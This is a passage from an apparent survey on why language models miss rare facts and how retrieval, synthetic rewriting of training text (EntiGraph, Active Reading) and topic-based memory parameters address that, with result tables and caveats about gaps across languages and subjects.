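If models fail on questions about rare facts because they lack those facts, a passage containing the answer should remove the disadvantage. Kandpal and colleagues tested this in 2022 by giving GPT-Neo models the 300 words of Wikipedia text around each answer in Natural Questions. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts. With these passages, the models did worse on common facts than on rare ones, as the human annotators had. This is further evidence that the questions about rare facts were not inherently harder.

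A real system has to find the passage first, so in a second test the researchers used BM25 to fetch three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. Retrieval improved the models' accuracy at every level of frequency, again most for rare facts, on which accuracy was no longer low. BM25 still found the answer slightly less often for rare facts, so retrieval did not completely remove the effect of frequency.

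### When a retrieved passage does harm

*When Not to Trust Language Models* shows that retrieval can also turn right answers into wrong ones. For each PopQA question, a neural search system called Contriever chose one Wikipedia paragraph to give GPT-3. The table compares GPT-3's answers with and without the paragraph.

| GPT-3's answer | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
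| Right both times | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with the paragraph | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without it | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

These figures imply that GPT-3 answered about 84% of questions correctly when the paragraph contained the answer. When the paragraph did not contain the answer, GPT-3 got about 10% right, compared with 22% when it had no paragraph. The main problem was the search, which found the answer for only 42% of questions.

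GPT-3 already knew many popular facts, so the researchers tried using retrieval only for unpopular subjects. For each relation, they chose the page-view threshold that gave the best accuracy on a development set. The best version combined Contriever with background passages that GPT-3 wrote itself and scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. Without the self-written passages, a rule that always chose correctly between memory and retrieval would have scored 51%, so popularity seems to be a useful but imperfect guide to when to retrieve.

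The rule also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half, because with BM25 the model needed retrieval for only 40% of PopQA questions. The saving was 15% on EntityQuestions, which mostly concerns less popular entities. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters benefited less because they needed retrieval for almost every question. Thresholds set for GPT-3 would probably be too high for current models, which know many more obscure facts.

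### Search with newer models

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on closed-book questions and on questions that require a search tool. All the closed-book answers appear in Wikipedia. The researchers chose the least common topics among those that interest many users, then kept the questions that were difficult for open models.

| Model | Closed-book questions | Search questions |
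|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |

Across all 15 models, accuracy ranged from 15.8% to 76.4% on the closed-book questions and from 60.0% to 83.8% on the search questions. The much narrower range with search suggests that how much a model has stored matters less when it can search. The closed-book and search sets contain different questions, so the gap between the columns does not measure the effect of search.

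*Think Before You Link* (2026) tests rare entities more directly. Models used a Wikipedia search tool to identify which entity a name in a multilingual text referred to. On the whole dataset, a smaller model with thinking did about as well as an 8-billion-parameter model without it, but on rare entities the smaller model was 5–7% ahead. Models without thinking ran more searches and found the right entity more often, yet their final answers were less accurate. Using the search results well was therefore a larger obstacle than finding the right entity, although even the better search method found it on the first attempt only 25–40% of the time.

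Neural search systems learn from text, so rare names can cause them problems too. According to *RPDR* (2026), when obscure people share a common first name like "John", such a system may match that name and give little weight to the rest. This may be why BM25 worked better than Contriever for the least popular PopQA subjects, even though Contriever was better overall.

In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested how easily neural search can find an entity from the opening Wikipedia paragraph of a related one. For example, a system might have to find a particular church from the opening paragraph on Romanesque architecture. Each system ranked the target among 799 unrelated entities and succeeded if it placed the target in the top 50. The search system Contriever succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance. Searches are much easier when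 the question names its subject, as questions usually do. The researchers also added Wikipedia descriptions of hard-to-find entities to the documents that mention them, which improved search results on three benchmarks.

Retrieval can't supply a fact that is missing from the collection it searches. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) reports results for a system that answers questions about pictures using retrieved text. The system's accuracy was 74.3% for entities with more than 10,000 monthly page views and 41.2% for those with fewer than 100. In a manual check of 1,200 errors, 26% involved entities missing from the collection and 12% involved entities that the search failed to find. These figures are only weak evidence about retrieval, because they come from an appendix answering a reviewer and obscure entities may also be harder to recognise in a picture.

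A model can answer wrongly even after a successful search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), which concerns outdated rather than rare facts, found that search raised accuracy on factual claims by 27 to 42 points. But when open models answered sports questions from the short extracts in the search results, 20% of their answers were out of date, compared with only one answer in 48 when they cited a page they had opened.

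### Turning a small corpus into a large one

If a model fails on a fact because the text states it too seldom or too uniformly, developers can generate more text about it. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, did this with 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, works as follows:

- GPT-4 Turbo lists the important people, places, concepts and other entities in a document.
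- For pairs and groups of three entities, it writes a passage about how they are related, with the source document in the prompt.
- Llama 3 8B trains on these passages, mixed with some general text.

A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so even a short one can produce a lot of text. The generated text totaled 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as in the original documents.

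Training for two passes on EntiGraph's synthetic text raised closed-book accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents alone reduced accuracy to below 39.5%. The researchers also trained on repeated rewordings of the documents, up to 38 million tokens, but accuracy improved more slowly. EntiGraph's advantage therefore does not come only from having more text. This agrees with the finding that reformulations usually help more than paraphrases.

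Retrieval raised scores more than training on the generated text did. The original Llama model scored 60.4% with a search system that found the right article for 99.6% of questions. Training alone provided about 80% of the improvement that retrieval did. The trained model scored 62.6% with the same search, slightly better than with either method alone.

Yang and colleagues explain how a model can learn more from text that adds no new facts. Suppose one chapter connects A with B and another connects B with C. In their simplified theory, a model memorises these two connections but does not work out the one between A and C. A generated passage about A and C states it directly. After t passages, the share of connections that the model knows is roughly

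p + C × (1 − Σₖ μₖ × (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share stated in the originals, and C is the further share that follows from them. The connections fall into groups, where μₖ is the relative size of group k and aₖ is the chance that a new passage reveals a given connection in that group. Easy connections appear early and difficult ones much later, so progress slows. Accuracy can't rise beyond what the originals imply. The formula's close fit to the measured results is weak support for the theory, because a sum of many such terms can fit most smoothly rising curves.

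### Letting the model choose how to study

EntiGraph uses the same procedure for every document. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) instead prompts a model to suggest ways of studying each document, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one. The model then applies each suggestion separately to write new training text. A second version also tells the model what kind of test to prepare for and has it start by generating likely questions.

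The researchers tested this on 3,449 obscure questions from SimpleQA whose answers have a Wikipedia source. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the source articles, generating about 4 billion words with each rewriting method.

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% |
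| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3% |

The untrained model scored 65.9% with the relevant articles in the prompt, about the same as the best trained model without them. But a 70-billion-parameter model with the articles scored 90.6%, so these results don't show that training can replace good retrieval.

Lin and colleagues checked whether Active Reading did better simply because its text contained more of the answers. In a sample of 100 questions, the generated question-and-answer text contained the answers to the most questions but led to lower accuracy than Active Reading. Active Reading texts about the same article shared fewer phrases, which suggests that their variety helped. The researchers did not test variety separately from the methods' other differences, so this is only a correlation.

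The method's accuracy fell substantially when the researchers made the collection of articles 16 times larger, even though it was still less than 2% of Wikipedia. They recovered the accuracy by raising the learning rate 30-fold and mixing in much more general text. The number of training steps on the original articles stayed at 5,000, while the model also trained on many more Wikipedia articles. Lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to explain the initial decline, but the researchers don't know why general text helps.

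They then applied the method to 6 million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens. The model made four passes through these and an equal amount of general text, for a total of 8 trillion tokens, more than half the 15 trillion used to pretrain Llama 3. Accuracy on the full SimpleQA test rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, compared with 17.1% for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. This was still far below the 66.3% achieved with the small collection, although the two sets of questions differ. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by only about two points.

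### Errors in the generated text

A rewriting model may introduce errors, which a model trained on its output can then learn as effectively as true facts. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by including the source document in every prompt. They also asked the trained models to summarise the articles from memory and used GPT-4 to count false claims. The EntiGraph model made only slightly more false claims as its summaries grew longer, while the model trained on the original articles made many more. EntiGraph also led to fewer false claims than paraphrasing.

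These results are reassuring, but they concern the trained model's summaries and don't show how many errors the generated passages contained. GPT-4 was also judging the effects of text that a version of GPT-4 had written. The Active Reading results suggest that a stronger model doesn't always produce better training text. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% after training on its own text, but 62.3% after training on text from a 70-billion-parameter model. Both scores cover only the facts in the test, so they could miss invented details about other things.

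### Separate parameters for rare knowledge

Another approach changes where a model stores rare facts. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, combined a small main model, which is always active, with a large bank of parameters divided by topic. It works in three stages:

- Before training, a program sorts 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by topic. It splits each group into 16 smaller ones and repeats this twice more, which gives 65,536 groups at the fourth level.
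- Each group can have its own block of parameters. When the model trains on a document, the program attaches only the blocks for that document's groups. Training updates these blocks, and usually the main model too.
- When a user asks a question, the program finds the closest group at each level and attaches its block.

If the blocks at the four levels contain s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ parameters, then

attached parameters = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

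total bank = 16s₁ + 256s₂ + 4,096s₃ + 65,536s₄

The smallest main model has 160 million parameters. It uses 18 million more for each question, from a bank of 4.6 billion.

A third-level block receives updates from only about one document in 4,096, all on similar topics. Unrelated text therefore can't overwrite the block's contents, though it can still change the main model. This should reduce the forgetting and interference that make rare facts hard to learn.

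The table shows average accuracy on seven tests that require specific knowledge. As a control, the researchers trained a general block the same size as the attached ones and used it for every question.

| Main model | No memory | General block | Topic blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million parameters | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

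The models with memory trained on twice as much text as those without, but so did the general blocks. Most of the gain therefore comes from choosing blocks by topic. But the topic blocks also give the whole system far more capacity, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from reduced forgetting.

The clearest result for rare facts comes from a test on the atomic numbers of elements. On the least-mentioned fifth of the elements, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 17% without the memory bank and 83% with it. Each fifth contains only about 24 elements, so the model got roughly four right without the bank and 20 with it. To check that the model was using the bank, the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of it in the 410-million-parameter version. Accuracy over all the elements fell from 70% to 20%.

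Total time for a 40-token answer rose by only about 5% with the bank in ordinary computer memory. Training the smallest model with its bank took up to 1.7 times as much computation as training it alone. The banks need 9 to 42 gigabytes of storage.

For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, topic blocks raised accuracy from 46.9% to 52.4%, while retrieval from Wikipedia raised it to 49.2%. The retrieval system was basic, and these small models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a better system might outperform topic blocks. For the 410-million-parameter model, combining both methods worked slightly better than either alone.

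### Which failure each remedy addresses

The table also includes thinking, and data selection that gives rare facts a larger share of training.

| Remedy | Never stored | Forgotten | Stored but not extractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Yes, if search finds the fact | Yes, if search finds the fact | Yes, if search finds the fact |
| Varied rewriting | Yes | Probably, through more exposures | Probably, through more variety |
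| Separate memory | Yes, through more capacity | Probably, through fewer unrelated updates | Not tested separately |
| Data selection | Yes, for the facts it keeps | Probably, through shorter gaps | Little direct evidence |
| Thinking | Rarely | Rarely | Often |

Because retrieval covers the most cases, its success reveals little about why a model failed. Rewriting reveals more, because training on varied text worked much better than repeating the original articles. However, the experiments did not check whether models trained on the repeated articles had stored the facts but could not extract them. Having those models complete passages from the articles, as in WikiProfile's storage test, would help show this.

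### Whose knowledge remains badly served

The evidence is strongest for language. Gaber and colleagues found that learning a fact in English helps a model very little with questions in Arabic, so improving its English knowledge may do little for Arabic speakers. Retrieval could help by finding an English source, but the model must then match names across languages. Pouransari and colleagues did not test their memory design in multilingual settings.

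Accuracy also varies widely by subject. In Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-4 was much less accurate on academic entities than on films. In finance, Active Reading raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions about company reports from 6.0% to 26.8%. Without this training, the model scored 44.4% when the relevant reports were in the prompt, so retrieval remains the better choice for such material when the documents are available.

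There is much less evidence about regions. *When Not to Trust Language Models* suggests that models have probably learned less about minority groups, but this is an inference from the effect of popularity, not a measurement. To measure regional gaps, researchers would need to ask models the same kinds of questions about places in different regions and compare the results with the amount of text available about each place.
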